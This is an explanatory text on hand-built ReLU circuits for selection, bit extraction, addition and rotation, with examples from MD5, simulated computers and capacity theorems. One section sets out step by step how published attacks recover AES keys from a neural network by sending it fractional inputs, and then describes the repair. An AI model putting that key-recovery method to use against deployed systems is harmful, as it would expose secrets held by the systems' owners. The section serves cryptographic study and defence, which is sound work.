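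The hash function MD5 uses selection on single bits. Rivest (1992), in *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, defines a procedure that turns a message of any length into a 128-bit fingerprint. It works on 32-bit words, and its first round combines three of them, b, c and d, with the function (b AND c) OR (NOT b AND d). In each bit position this means "c if b, otherwise d". Rivest notes that addition could replace the OR, because the two terms are never both 1. The function is therefore a selection with M = 1:

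ReLU(b + c − 1) + ReLU(d − b)

| b | c | d | ReLU(b + c − 1) | ReLU(d − b) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A word takes 64 units, two per bit. The first round applies the function 16 times, so it takes 1,024 units if each application has its own. The second round uses a different selection, "b if d, otherwise c", which is ReLU(b + d − 1) + ReLU(c − d). In both rounds, the control bit is the input with a positive weight in one unit of the pair and a negative weight in the other. Such pairs are worth looking for in Jane Street's puzzle network, which computes a hash function.

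### Selection in simulated computers

Bates's Turing-machine network has to choose among three possible symbols at every step, because it doesn't store the current contents of the tape. It keeps the original tape and a record of each past step, including the head's position and the symbol written there. One step of the simulated machine runs as follows:

1. The 30 AND units select the next state, the symbol to write and the direction of movement.
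2. A chain of seven full adders computes the new head position. It adds 1 for a move to the right, and for a move to the left it adds a word of all 1s, which has the effect of subtracting 1.
3. Attention layers, which look up entries in a stored sequence, check whether the head has been at the new position before. If it has, they find the symbol last written there. Another attention layer looks up the symbol on the original tape.
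4. Three feedforward layers select the last written symbol if there is one, otherwise the original symbol, and otherwise the symbol for an empty position.

The conjunction rule gives one set of weights for such a choice. Let w be 1 if the machine has written at the position, and let t be 1 if the position lies on the original tape. For a given symbol, let p be 1 if it was the last one written there and q be 1 if it was there originally. The output bit for that symbol is

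ReLU(p + w − 1) + ReLU(q + t − w − 1),

and the bit for the empty symbol also gets ReLU(1 − w − t). The negative weights on w give the written symbol priority, since they switch off the other terms whenever w is 1.

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* had earlier used selection to decide which instruction to run next. Its simulated computer has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a given instruction if the result is zero or negative. The network copies data to and from memory using switches with what the paper calls "a large positive constant". The jump itself needs only a constant of 1, because addresses consist of entries of −1 and +1. Let f be 1 if the program should jump, r an entry of the next address in line and s the matching entry of the jump address. The new entry is

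2ReLU(r − f) + 2ReLU(s − (1 − f)) − 1.

ReLU turns −1 into 0, and the outer 2 and −1 restore the original encoding.

Later designs kept the selection but changed the architecture around it. Liang and colleagues removed attention and needed 23 layers, four of them for a conditional jump. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 instructions into eight layers. The 2023 design needed ten layers by Turkcan's count, or nine by its own lemma. All 22 instructions in Loom share one subtraction layer, and earlier layers use selections to prepare the operands so that the subtraction gives the right answer. Loom runs a 284-instruction Sudoku solver.

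The most recent work writes such circuits into existing language models. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, adds arithmetic circuits to two pretrained models without training, and the models reach 99.17% and 100% accuracy on six-digit problems. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) takes a compiler that had put a simulated processor into the language model Qwen3.5-4B and extends it to embed a small trained network instead.

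In all these designs, people or compilers set the selection weights. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis argue that training would struggle to find such weights, because only a narrow region of them produces sharp choices. They suspect that trained networks that generalise well may use algorithms without conditional branches. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) avoids this difficulty by having the programmer write the conditional. In its image task, a network should leave a picture of the digit 1 unchanged and turn any other picture into a 1. The network has three parallel paths. The first copies the picture using weights that stay fixed during training, the second determines whether the picture shows a 1, and the third learns to draw the replacement.

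## Splitting an integer into bits, adding, and putting it back together

As well as selecting between 32-bit words, MD5 adds them, drops whatever overflows 32 bits, and rotates the result, moving the top bits to the bottom. Selection and rotation are simple when every bit has its own position in the network's vector, but addition is simplest when a whole word is one number. A network that computes a function like MD5 may therefore have to convert between the two forms.

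Recomposing an integer from its bits takes one row of weights. A byte with bits b₇ to b₀ stands for 128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀, so 10110010 gives 128 + 32 + 16 + 2 = 178. The next layer can include these weights in its own, so the sum doesn't need a separate unit. Bit extraction is harder because the lowest bit alternates between 0 and 1, changing 255 times as the integer n goes from 0 to 255, and no weighted sum of n can do that.

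### The step

Extraction starts from a pair of units that detects whether an integer n has reached a threshold t:

[n ≥ t] = ReLU(n − t + 1) − ReLU(n − t)

The square brackets stand for 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 if it doesn't. This pair of units forms a step, using Krishnan and Mossel's difference of two ReLUs with z = n − t. When n is below t, both units output 0. When n is t or more, the first unit outputs 1 more than the second.

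A step is exact only on integers, because its output is a linear ramp from 0 to 1 as n goes from t − 1 to t. *Deep Neural Networks* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2022) gives a version for any finite set of numbers, in which the ramp fits between the threshold and the next lower number in the set. The ramp has a slope of 1 for integers but needs a slope of 1,024 for multiples of 1/1,024, so more finely spaced numbers require larger weights.

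### Extracting bits from the top down

Greedy subtraction finds the bits of a byte n, starting with the highest. If n is at least 128, the top bit is 1 and the network subtracts 128. It then compares the remainder with 64, and so on down to 1.

Each layer has three main units: r holds the remainder, and p and q form the step. If the layer has just tested the threshold T, the new remainder is r − T(p − q). All three units in the next layer therefore have weights of 1, −T and T on r, p and q, and differ only in their biases. For n = 178:

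| Layer | Tests for | Weights on the previous r, p, q | Biases of r, p, q | r | p | q | Bit, p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1 (on n) | 0, −127, −128 | 178 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 1, −128, 128 | 0, −63, −64 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 | 1, −64, 64 | 0, −31, −32 | 50 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1, −32, 32 | 0, −15, −16 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 1, −16, 16 | 0, −7, −8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
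| 6 | 4 | 1, −8, 8 | 0, −3, −4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1, −4, 4 | 0, −1, −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last remainder is 0 or 1, so it is the lowest bit. The readout computes this bit as r − 2p + 2q = 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the eight bits are 10110010.

Each layer also has to pass on the bits already found. One unit, ReLU(p − q), stores the newest bit, and other units copy the older ones. Layer 7 therefore has nine units, and the whole network has 42. The same design for a 32-bit word takes 558 units in 31 layers.

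The network can also double the remainder at each step and keep the threshold fixed. *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov, 1998) does this with a fraction between 0 and 1 and a threshold of ½. For 178, the values to compare with 128 are 178, 100, 200, 144, 32, 64, 128 and 0, which again give 10110010. After the first layer, every layer has the same weights (2, −256 and 256) and the same biases, so a recurrent network, which applies one layer repeatedly, can extract any number of bits.

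### Trading depth for width

A single hidden layer can also extract all the bits. Bit k, the one worth 2ᵏ, changes whenever n passes a multiple of 2ᵏ, so it equals

[n ≥ 2ᵏ] − [n ≥ 2·2ᵏ] + [n ≥ 3·2ᵏ] − …

There are 11 positive multiples of 16 up to 178, an odd number, so the bit worth 16 is 1. There are 22 multiples of 8, an even number, so the bit worth 8 is 0. Neighbouring steps share a unit, so for a byte the 255 units ReLU(n), ReLU(n − 1), …, ReLU(n − 254) are enough for every threshold. Eight readouts compute the bits from these units. The readout for the lowest bit has weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on, as in the parity formula for many bits, with n in place of the count.

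Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) extract several bits at a time in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. With blocks of four bits, the first layer compares a byte with the 15 multiples of 16 from 16 to 240, which gives the top four bits and a remainder below 16. The second layer compares that remainder with every threshold from 1 to 15. The construction takes 50 units when built from steps.

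A third design takes the triangle map that computes the parity of many bits and applies it to n itself. For bytes, the map is 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 128), and applying it eight times gives 0 if n is even and 256 if n is odd. For example, 178 goes to 156, 200, 112, 224, 64, 128, 256 and finally 0. This works because the value always stays between 0 and 256, and after k of the eight steps it is 2ᵏ times a whole number with the same parity as n. After the eighth step it is a multiple of 256, so it can only be 0 or 256.

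Telgarsky (2015), *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, uses two layers for each fold because the map there ends in another ReLU. Here the folded value is never negative, so that ReLU can be dropped and the linear map before it merged into the next layer. Each fold then takes one layer of two units, and the number of folds is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the range. Telgarsky (2016), *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, explains why so few folds are enough. Applying a triangle wave with s peaks to one with t peaks gives 2st peaks, whereas adding two functions only adds their numbers of pieces.

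Folding by itself gives only the lowest bit. The intermediate values encode the others in Gray code, where each digit after the first is the XOR of a bit of n with the bit above it. For n = 178, we start from 178.5 so that no value lands exactly on 128. The values before each fold are then 178.5, 155, 202, 108, 216, 80, 160 and 192. Comparing each with 128 gives 11101011, while 178 in binary is 10110010. The Gray code arises because every fold reverses the order of the upper half of the range. A search for units matching the bits of n in a folding network would therefore fail for most of the bits.

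For a byte, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Hidden layers | Widest layer | Total units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thresholds at once | 1 | 255 | 255 | all 8 bits |
| Two blocks of four bits | 2 | 31 | 50 | all 8 bits |
| Greedy subtraction | 7 | 9 | 42 | all 8 bits |
| Folding | 8 | 2 | 16 | lowest bit |

The single-layer design can hardly be made smaller. The lowest bit alternates between 0 and 1 across the 255 gaps between consecutive integers, so its graph needs at least 255 straight pieces. One hidden layer of m units produces at most m + 1 pieces, so the layer needs at least 254 units. Telgarsky's bound also covers approximate answers. On 2³² evenly spaced points with alternating labels, a network of two layers with 11,500 units each gets at least a sixth of the labels wrong.

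No other mix of depth and width does much better than extracting bits in blocks. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues prove that if a network with W parameters and L layers computes the lowest bit of every m-bit integer, even with errors of almost ½, then m is at most a constant times L log(W/L). Their block construction achieves this rate, so extracting all the bits takes a network about as large as extracting only the lowest one.

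Published constructions can be far larger than necessary. Kratsios and colleagues rebuild a number from its bits in one layer, but their bound on the width needed to split a number into bits grows with the largest representable number. For signed numbers with eight binary digits before the point and seven after it, their formulas allow 39 layers and a width of about 263,000.

The folding design also needs ramps with slopes of 2 and −2, which the count of units doesn't capture. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) points out that if the triangle map is scaled down by half or more, repeating it produces only a flatter copy of the first triangle, with no extra peaks. The advantage of depth for this function disappears if networks are compared by the size of their weights instead of the number of units.

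### Testing for one value

An integer equals t when it has reached t but not t + 1. Subtracting one step from the other gives the equality test:

[n = t] = [n ≥ t] − [n ≥ t + 1]
= ReLU(n − t + 1) − 2ReLU(n − t) + ReLU(n − t − 1)

| n − t | ReLU(n − t + 1) | −2ReLU(n − t) | ReLU(n − t − 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

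From there on, each increase in n adds 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. In a weight matrix, the test appears as three units with identical input weights, biases spaced one apart, and outgoing weights in the ratio 1, −2, 1. A network that ends in such tests outputs 0 for almost every input, as Jane Street's puzzle network does.

If the network already has the bits of n, a single unit can test whether n equals 178, because the test is a conjunction of eight literals. Four bits must be 1, so the bias is −3 and the unit is ReLU(b₇ − b₆ + b₅ + b₄ − b₃ − b₂ + b₁ − b₀ − 3).

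A network can implement a lookup table with one equality test for each possible value of n, just as it can implement a truth table with one unit per row. Kratsios and colleagues use such a lookup to prove that a ReLU network can represent every function on a computer's finite set of numbers, though they describe the worst-case network size as "wildly infeasible".

### Adding

A full adder takes two bits and a carry from the position below. Let s be the sum of the three, so that s is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The new carry is 1 when s has reached 2, and the sum bit is whatever remains after subtracting 2 for the carry:

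carry = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)
sum bit = ReLU(s) − 2 × carry

| s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | Carry | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A full adder can be built from three units in one layer. Bates's version, which keeps every intermediate value at 0 or 1, takes eight layers: three for each of its two half adders and two for the OR of their carries.

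A ripple-carry adder adds two words by chaining full adders together, starting at the lowest bit. Each full adder needs the carry from the one below. Adding 1 to 255 is a worst case for 8-bit words, because the carry passes through all eight positions. With the three-unit adder, adding w-bit words takes w layers. The chain of seven full adders in Bates's Turing-machine network takes 56 layers to move the head by one place.

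Steps can also compute all the carries at once. Position k receives a carry exactly when the parts of the two numbers below it add up to at least 2ᵏ. Those parts are weighted sums of bits, so with Aₖ and Bₖ for the integers formed by the lowest k bits of each word,

cₖ = ReLU(Aₖ + Bₖ − 2ᵏ + 1) − ReLU(Aₖ + Bₖ − 2ᵏ).

The sum bit at position k is then aₖ + bₖ + cₖ − 2cₖ₊₁, which a readout can compute. One hidden layer can add two words of any length, using two units for each carry and one unit per position to pass on aₖ + bₖ.

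In binary, 178 + 109 is 10110010 + 01101101. The lowest five bits are worth 18 and 13, which add up to 31, one short of the 32 needed for a carry into position 5. The lowest six are worth 50 and 45, which add up to 95. This is more than 64, so position 6 receives a carry. Position 7 also receives one and produces a final carry out of the byte. The eight sum bits are 00011111, or 31, and the final carry is worth 256, giving 287.

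The parallel version is faster but needs large weights. For a 32-bit word they go up to 2³¹, beyond the range in which single-precision floating point can represent every integer. The ripple version uses weights no larger than 2, and its values never exceed 3.

Computer words wrap around, so in byte arithmetic 178 + 109 is 31. With separate bits, the network just ignores the last carry. With integers, it subtracts 2ʷ times the carry, where w is the number of bits:

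x + y − 2ʷ[x + y ≥ 2ʷ]

In the example, this gives 287 − 256 = 31. The calculation takes three units, two for the step and one to pass on x + y. MD5 adds four words before each rotation, and their total can reach 2³², 2·2³² and 3·2³², so the network needs three steps and subtracts 2³² for each threshold reached. For subtraction, the network adds 2ʷ to x − y whenever y is greater than x.

### Shifts and rotations

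Rotating 10110010 left by three places gives 10010101. Each bit keeps its value and changes position, so the weight matrix is an identity matrix with its rows in a different order. A shift drops bits from one end and fills the other with zeros, so some rows contain only zeros. Kratsios and colleagues give each shift its own layer, but it can be merged into the next layer by reordering that layer's weights. A rotation may therefore add no units to the network, and the only sign of it may be a gate in the next layer that takes its inputs from unexpected positions.

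The same rotation is much harder on a w-bit integer x. The rotated number is 2ˢx − (2ʷ − 1)h, where h is the number formed by the s bits that wrap around, and finding h requires step functions. For the 8-bit integer 178 rotated left by three, h is 101 in binary, or 5, so the result is 8 × 178 − 255 × 5 = 149, which is 10010101 in binary.

### Packing many bits into one number

Greedy subtraction is not limited to 8 or 32 bits. If a weight can have a thousand binary digits, a deep enough network can unpack a thousand bits from it. Several theorems about the power of neural networks rely on this.

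One group of them concerns the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a network can give every possible combination of yes/no labels as its weights vary. It measures how much arbitrary information the weights can hold. Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov store M labels as binary digits in each of N weights. The input specifies a weight and a digit. The first unit picks out the weight, the doubling method extracts its digits in turn, and a layer of ANDs selects the specified digit. The MN labels are arbitrary, so the VC dimension is at least MN. For a network with W parameters and L layers, this is about WL/4, so a deeper network can store more in the same number of weights. The construction assumes that weights have about L/2 binary digits and uses threshold units to extract them.

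Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues extend this to ReLU networks, using blocks that raise the capacity to the order of WL log(W/L). They also prove an upper bound of order WL log W, so the packing is nearly optimal. A weight with m packed digits needs ramps of slope about 2ᵐ⁺² to separate neighbouring values.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the method to memorise a dataset. They divide N labelled points into about √N groups and pack each group's positions and labels into two large integers. A network 12 units wide finds the group, unpacks the positions with a version of the triangle map until one matches the input, and outputs the corresponding label. The network needs about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, but each weight may need about √N bits. They prove that this precision is unavoidable. Reducing the parameters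 to N¹⁻ᵋ, for ε up to ½, requires weights of about Nᵋ bits, so the total number of bits stays near N. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) extracts the bits in groups, so that a wider network can be shallower.

In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) pack bits into a unit's output instead of its weights. They simulate a Turing machine with two stacks, lists in which a program can add, remove or read only the top item. Each stack is one fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A stack with 1, 0, 1 from the top down is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. The operations on a stack with value q are:

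- **Push:** q/4 + 1/4 adds a 0, and q/4 + 3/4 adds a 1.
- **Read the top:** limit 4q − 2 to the range from 0 to 1.
- **Pop:** 4q − 1 removes a 0, and 4q − 3 removes a 1.

Plain binary would not work because the fractions 0.0111…1 and 0.1000…0 have different first digits but can be arbitrarily close, so no ramp of fixed slope separates them. In the base-4 code, q is below ½ when the top item is 0 and at least ¾ when it is 1, so a slope of 4 is enough whatever the items below it are. Limiting a value to the range from 0 to 1 takes two ReLUs, so the top item can be read with a two-ReLU step that has a steeper ramp.

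With this encoding, 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Each stored bit adds two binary digits to the fraction, so the memory is unlimited only because the precision is unlimited. On a real computer, precision is limited and the stack soon runs out of room. Bates estimates that a 64-bit number lasts for nine pops in a variant that uses base 40.

He and Papakonstantinou obtain what looks like an impossible saving. Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every Boolean function of n bits needs a circuit of order 2ⁿ/n gates, if each gate takes a bounded number of inputs. They build a ReLU network for any such function with a number of connections of order 2ⁿᐟ², also with a bounded number of inputs per unit. For n = 20, it works as follows:

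1. Cut the truth table, with its 1,048,576 entries, into 1,024 rows of 1,024 bits, and store each row as one integer in the weights.
2. Use the first ten input bits to select a row, with equality tests and conditional copies.
3. Unpack that row by greedy subtraction, starting from 2¹⁰²³.
4. Use the other ten input bits to pick out one of the unpacked bits.

The 1,024 stored integers have 1,024 bits each and together hold the whole truth table. The network needs fewer connections because the digits of its weights store this information. When He and Papakonstantinou count those digits as part of a network's size, the saving disappears, and for large n some functions need a network of size greater than 2ⁿ⁻¹/n, in line with Shannon's bound.

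Extra precision also helps a network of a given size only up to a limit. Maass (1997), in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, shows that on Boolean inputs, a constant-depth network of piecewise-linear units needs only rational weights with a number of bits that grows polynomially with the network's size. Whether any learning algorithm can exploit even that much precision is a question He and Papakonstantinou leave open.

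## What the gates do when signals are not exactly 0 or 1

An exact gate's truth table covers only inputs of 0 and 1, but its units also return an output for 0.6. When x and y lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and s is their sum, the gates built so far compute the following:

| Gate | Formula | Value between 0 and 1 | Output for 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | ReLU(1 − x) | 1 − x | 0.4 |
| AND, one unit | ReLU(s − 1) | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.2 |
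| AND, two units | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − y) | the smaller of x and y | 0.6 |
| OR | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
| XOR, two conjunctions | ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) | the distance between x and y | 0 |
| XOR, by counting | s − 2ReLU(s − 1) | min(s, 2 − s) | 0.8 |

The two versions of AND have the same truth table, as do the two versions of XOR, but their outputs can differ when inputs are between 0 and 1. For example, at (0.5, 0.5), one version of XOR outputs 0 and the other outputs 1.

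NOT, OR and the one-unit AND are the connectives of Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use this logic to determine when two ReLU networks compute the same function. If the weights and biases are integers and the outputs stay between 0 and 1, each network corresponds to a formula. Apart from degenerate cases, two networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of the logic turn one formula into the other. Boolean logic adds the law that x OR x equals x, which fails here because 0.6 OR 0.6 is 1. Simplifying a network with Boolean algebra therefore preserves its truth table but may change its output when the inputs are not exactly 0 or 1.

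### Errors that grow with depth

Suppose 32 signals should all be 1, but each arrives as 0.99. A tree of two-input AND units combines them in five layers, and the values fall to 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.68. Each unit adds up the shortfalls of its inputs, so 32 shortfalls of 0.01 become 0.32. The shape of the tree makes no difference, because AND is associative in Łukasiewicz logic too. A single unit with 32 inputs computes 31.68 − 31, which is also 0.68. If each input is 0.96 instead, the output is 0.

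OR accumulates errors when its inputs are near 0, so 32 signals of 0.01 that should all be 0 give 0.32. Signals above 1 can also make AND output more than 0 when it should output 0. With 31 inputs at 1.01 and one at 0, the output is 0.31.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) notes that all the connectives turn multiples of 1/n into multiples of 1/n. If every signal is a whole number of hundredths, these errors therefore either disappear or stay at 0.01 or more, rather than fading gradually. The two-unit AND returns the smaller of its inputs, so it doesn't accumulate errors. For example, a tree of these gates over 32 inputs of 0.99 gives 0.99.

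Bit extraction can magnify an error far more than a tree of gates does. If 128 arrives as 127.99, greedy subtraction computes a top bit of 0.99 and subtracts 0.99 × 128 = 126.72, which leaves 1.27 instead of 0. The last two bits then come out as 0.27 and 0.73, so an input error of 0.01 puts the lowest bit closer to 1 than to 0. An error in the other direction does little harm, since 128.01 gives the correct bits except for a lowest bit of 0.01.

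### Restoring values near 0 and 1

A designer can remove small errors with a clamp, a function that returns 0 up to 1/3, returns 1 from 2/3 upwards and follows a straight line in between. The line has to rise by 1 over a distance of 1/3, so its slope is 3. One unit starts the rise at 1/3, and a second unit cancels it from 2/3 onwards:

clamp(x) = 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

This turns 0.68 into 1, but only just. If the 32 inputs had been 0.98, the tree would have given 0.36 and the clamp 0.08. It is safer to clamp after every two-input AND, because the result is then correct whenever both inputs are within 1/6 of the right bits. The clamp can merge with the gate, so it adds no layers:

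3(ReLU(x + y − 4/3) − ReLU(x + y − 5/3))

This AND takes two units instead of one. Networks that run many gates on shared units also need some kind of error correction between layers.

The clamp also fixes bit extraction. When clamp(n − t + 1) replaces the step [n ≥ t], any value within 1/3 of an integer gives the same result as the integer. For 127.99, the top bit is now 1 and the remainder is −0.01, which ReLU turns into 0.

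Between 1/3 and 2/3, the clamp triples a value's distance from 0.5. It turns 0.4 into 0.2, and a second clamp turns 0.2 into 0. After k clamps in a row, only inputs from an interval of width 1/3ᵏ are still strictly between 0 and 1. For five clamps, that width is about 0.004.

No ReLU network can shrink this interval to nothing. Perfect rounding jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, but a ReLU network is continuous, so between an input where it outputs 0 and one where it outputs 1, it must output every value in between. By the same argument that bounded the conditional copy, the weights limit the output to changing at most L times as fast as the input, so the interval is at least 1/L wide.

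### A cipher built from ReLU gates

Inputs between 0 and 1 are most dangerous when an adversary chooses them. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies this danger for AES, the most widely used standard cipher. AES-128 encrypts a 128-bit block with a 128-bit secret key. A network with a built-in cipher could decrypt its own inputs or check that a user is authorised. The attacker can send the network any numbers and read its outputs, but cannot see the key, which is stored in the network's weights.

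Shamir's talk *Deep Neural Cryptography* describes how to build the network from the only two kinds of operation AES needs, XOR and functions that map one byte to another. Each XOR takes two units, in the form ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x). The most important byte function is the S-box, a fixed substitution table with 256 entries. It follows the truth-table method, so each output bit has one unit for every corner of the eight-dimensional cube where that bit is 1. This is true at 128 of the 256 corners, so the eight bits take 8 × 128 = 1,024 units in one hidden layer. Sharing units between output bits would reduce this to 255, because one unit per input byte can serve all eight readouts, and the byte that maps to 0 needs no unit.

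Training cannot replace this construction. According to Shamir, every attempt to learn AES from pairs of plaintext and ciphertext has failed, because the networks memorise their examples and cannot encrypt new plaintexts.

### What real-valued inputs reveal

A single ReLU unit can detect one secret combination of n bits and output 0 for all others. An attacker who can send only bits may need about 2ⁿ queries to find the secret, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ if it has 64 bits. Shamir shows that an attacker who can send any number needs only n queries, or 64 in the same case. Each query sets every input to 0.5 and then raises one of them by n. The output is positive if the secret has a 1 in that position, because the input's weight is 1, and 0 if the secret has a 0 there, because the weight is −1. For the secret 101, the unit is ReLU(x − y + z − 1), and the three queries return 2.5, 0 and 2.5.

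The attack on AES uses small changes to an input. The cipher begins by XORing each plaintext bit x with a key bit k, and the network computes this as the distance between them. The attacker sends x = 0.01 and then x = −0.01, keeping the other inputs fixed:

| k | XOR output for x = 0.01 | XOR output for x = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

If k is 0, the rest of the network receives the same values both times, so the two ciphertexts are identical. If k is 1, the values differ, and the ciphertexts usually differ too. In a sample run of the code released with *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), this attack recovers all 128 key bits from 512 pairs of queries, or four pairs per bit.

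An obvious defence is to limit every input to the range from 0 to 1 with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), so that the attacker can no longer send −0.01. The S-box still gives the key away:

1. The attacker picks a plaintext byte and moves all eight of its bits inwards by a small amount ε, so that 0 becomes ε and 1 becomes 1 − ε. The XORs pass this on, and each S-box input is also ε away from a bit.
2. The unit for the nearest corner falls from 1 to 1 − 8ε. Every other corner unit has a total below zero and outputs 0. An S-box output bit of 1 therefore changes slightly, while an output bit of 0 stays exactly 0.
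3. All eight output bits stay the same only if they are all 0. The S-box gives 00000000 for just one input, 01010010.
4. The attacker tries plaintext bytes until the ciphertext stops changing. XORing that byte with 01010010 gives the key byte.

For example, if the stable plaintext byte is 11001100, the key byte is 10011110. Trying all 256 values for each of the 16 bytes takes 4,096 pairs of queries, which matches the number in the sample run for this case.

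Gerault and colleagues report a 100% success rate against full-round AES-128, and the code has a "Results Reproduced" badge from the International Association for Cryptologic Research. In *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, Kwangjo Kim (2026) also recovered every key in tests with 1,000 random keys on AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256.

The evidence is less clear for longer keys. Kim reports recovering the entire key at every length, with a number of queries proportional to the number of rounds. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, state that the known attacks reach only the first round key, which is the whole key in AES-128 but only half of it in AES-256. Kim and Lee need about 2³⁹ queries to find the second round key in AES-256. The two papers may give the attacker different access to the network.

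Shamir describes a similar attack on an XOR built from sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, so the weakness is not limited to ReLU. It can also affect a network that holds no secret, such as one that checks digital signatures. An attacker may find a list of real numbers that the network accepts as a valid signature, even though it would reject any forged signature made of bits.

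### The repair and its cost

In a later version of the talk, Shamir points out that no continuous network can turn every input into a bit, so a tighter clamp alone cannot stop the attack. The repair clamps each input coordinate with the function derived above and also hides the network's output when any coordinate is between 1/3 and 2/3, the danger zone where the clamp might not return a bit.

To hide the output, the network computes a mask. Each input x contributes

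3(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3) + ReLU(x − 1)),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/3, stays at 1 until x = 2/3 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The slides omit the factor of 3, without which the plateau would be only 1/3 high. The mask is the sum of these contributions, so it is at least 1 throughout the danger zone and 0 when every input is a bit.

The network clamps the cipher's output bits as well, so none of them can exceed 1. It then subtracts the mask from each bit and applies ReLU, which gives 0 everywhere in the danger zone. If the inputs are bits, the mask is 0 and the ciphertext comes out unchanged.

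Outside the danger zone, the clamped inputs are exact bits, and the cipher encrypts them correctly. The mask may reduce the output values, but it depends only on numbers that the attacker chose. If one input is 0.2 and the rest are bits, the mask is 0.6 and every 1 in the ciphertext appears as 0.4. The attacker could have calculated this output from the ciphertext of an ordinary binary message, so the query reveals nothing more about the key.

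Gerault and colleagues prove that the repair is secure and adds a constant number of layers, with extra units in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs. In the *Deep Neural Cryptography* benchmark, the repair increases running time by 2.8% for a single block and 0.3% for 10,000 blocks. The protected network processes 10,000 blocks in 11 milliseconds, compared with 539 milliseconds for a run of GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters.

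### Which integers a number format can hold

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually run networks in floating-point formats. A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. A format that stores p digits after the leading 1 represents every integer up to 2ᵖ⁺¹, which follows from a lemma in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024).

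| Format | Stored digits, p | Every integer up to |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 2⁸ = 256 |
| float16 | 10 | 2¹¹ = 2,048 |
| float32 | 23 | 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 |
| float64 | 52 | 2⁵³ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ |

A 32-bit float cannot represent every 32-bit word exactly. The smallest positive integer it cannot represent is 16,777,217, which rounds to 16,777,216. Between 2³¹ and 2³², neighbouring floats are 256 apart, so rounding destroys the lowest eight bits of any word whose top bit is 1. A network that computes MD5 in float32 therefore has to split each word, for example into 32 separate bits or two 16-bit halves. With 16-bit halves, adding four words gives at most 2¹⁸ − 1 in each half, including the carry, which float32 represents exactly. In float64, a whole word and the sum of four words each fit in one number.

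The 16-bit formats represent fewer integers exactly. Bfloat16 can represent every byte, but not every sum of two bytes. In the earlier example, 178 + 109 should give 287, which wraps around to 31, but bfloat16 rounds 287 to 288, so the result is 32. Float16 would get this sum right, but its largest finite number is 65,504, so it cannot store the weight 2¹⁶ needed to recompose a 17-bit integer. An 8-bit format with three stored binary digits would represent every integer only up to 16.

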